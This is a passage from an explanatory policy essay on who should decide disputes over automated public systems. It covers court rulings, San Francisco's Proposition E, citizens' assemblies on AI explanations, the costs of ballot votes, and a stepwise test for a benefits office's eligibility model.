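After voters kept cash bail, the courts restricted it on constitutional grounds. In January 2021, Gerald Kowalczyk bought a $7 cheeseburger with a credit card he had found. He had more than 60 earlier convictions, and the risk assessment put him in the highest category. A judge set bail at $75,000, which he could not afford, and then refused him bail altogether. The California Supreme Court held in April 2026 that most people accused of crimes have a right to release before trial, and that judges can't defeat that right by setting bail a person can't pay. Kowalczyk had been released long before the ruling, after six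 months in jail.

This ruling may achieve less than its supporters hope. The same court had already restricted unaffordable bail in 2021, but researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles found no evidence that this reduced the number of people in jail before trial or the bail amounts judges set, according to the Marshall Project. The Daily Journal reports that one of the judges in the 2026 case wrote separately that statewide reform would need funding from the legislature and the executive.

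### San Francisco's vote on police technology

In March 2024, about 54% of San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which lets the police use new surveillance technology before the elected Board of Supervisors approves a policy for it. A 2019 ordinance had required the board's approval before any city department used such technology. Under Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed put on the ballot, the police must submit a policy within a year of starting. They can then keep using the technology unless the supervisors pass an ordinance rejecting the policy.

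Under Proposition E, the police can keep a technology if the supervisors do nothing, whereas the old rule would have denied it to them. A Swiss urgent law can also take effect before voters approve it, but if enough of them challenge it, it lapses unless they vote to keep it. Proposition E would therefore be a poor model for a city that worries its supervisors will be too busy to review a system.

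Proposition E changed the oversight rule itself, so its effect on technology was more direct than Proposition 25's. But it also loosened the rules on police car chases and reduced paperwork for officers. A voter who wanted less paperwork but no new surveillance had to accept or reject both, so the 54% doesn't measure support for the technology either.

### Citizens' assemblies

An assembly of ordinary residents can be a middle option between an expert board and a ballot. Organisers choose the members by lottery so that they resemble the population, and the members hear evidence from several sides before they agree on recommendations. They have more time to study the question than most voters and, unlike a council, don't have to balance a budget.

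In 2019, two British citizens' juries, a smaller version of an assembly, considered automated decisions. They met in Coventry and Manchester for five days each, with 18 members per jury. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, wanted to know whether people would accept a less accurate AI system in return for an explanation of its decisions. The jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients. They cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice.

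The two organisations used these findings in their 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, which treats the right explanation as depending on context. The juries therefore influenced advice to organisations, but they had no power to stop any system. Thirty-six people are also too few to measure national opinion.

Ireland has held assemblies before national referendums. Voters legalised abortion in 2018 after an assembly had recommended it, but in 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that also followed an assembly. An assembly doesn't guarantee that the public will agree with its members, or that politicians will put the members' wording on the ballot.

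For the benefits model, an assembly could suggest how many wrongful stops per hundred the city should tolerate and how much it should pay the people affected. Whoever chooses the question and the witnesses can influence the answer, so the council should share that choice with the board and groups that represent claimants. The council should also have to reply to each recommendation in writing.

### Whether a vote is worth the trouble

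A separate city-wide ballot might cost €500,000 (an invented figure), about a fifth of the €2.4 million that the benefits model was worth in the earlier example. Holding the vote on the day of a regular election would cost much less, but the city might have to wait a year or more, which matters less if the fallback is harmless. Californians voted on SB 10 twenty-six months after the governor signed it.

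Voters also know little about most automated systems, though legislators may not know much more. Voters can follow the advice of organisations they trust, but this works badly when those organisations disagree, as civil rights groups and reformers did over Proposition 25. It is better to have experts settle as many of the facts as possible before the vote. If the city could answer the question by running a pilot for a year or less, it should usually do that first.

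The influence of money is the most serious objection, though the side that raised more money on Proposition 25 lost, and lobbyists try to influence legislators too. Money did pay for the petition that delayed the law. At $7.59 for each signature required, an industry can afford to put a law on hold, while people who have just lost their benefits can't. Holding the vote sooner would help only a little, because even a six-month delay would have protected about $280 million in bail fees. A stronger safeguard is to keep the law in force during the campaign, as Switzerland does with urgent laws.

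### A test for the benefits office

Before escalating a dispute about the model, the board should write it down as a single question and work through the following steps.

1. Ask whether somebody could find the answer by checking files or running a trial. If so, leave it with experts and keep any pause short enough for them to finish.
2. Ask whether the answer depends on a law or right that already binds the office. If so, take it to court. The board should be able to do this itself instead of waiting for a claimant to sue, and it should ask the court for an interim hold on the disputed decisions.
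3. If people would still disagree after agreeing on the facts and the law, send the question to the council, together with the error rates and who bears the losses.
4. If the council has a strong financial stake or has missed its deadline, convene an assembly and consider a popular vote. The question must be general, make sense as a yes or no, and leave existing protections for minorities in place.
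5. Before sending the question anywhere, write down what happens to the model in the meantime and what happens if nobody answers.

In the dispute about people with irregular wages, reviewers recheck the files and confirm the error rates of 3% and 1%. The board then asks a court whether the gap is unlawful. If it is, the office has to change the model, whatever the council or the voters would prefer. If the court finds the gap lawful, the council has to decide whether the savings justify it.

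If the ninety days of pauses have run out by then and the board lacks the evidence for a veto, the model can restart for up to a year, as long as the city keeps paying any claimant who appeals. It then lapses unless the council votes to keep it. This puts the burden on the people who want the model and control the council's agenda. The planned extension to housing claims should not start until it is approved, because no claimant depends on it yet.

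If the council's budget already relies on the expected savings, an assembly could review the evidence and draft a question for the next regular election. It would be suitable to ask voters whether the city should let software stop a benefit payment before a person has checked the case, but not whether people with irregular wages should keep their right to appeal.
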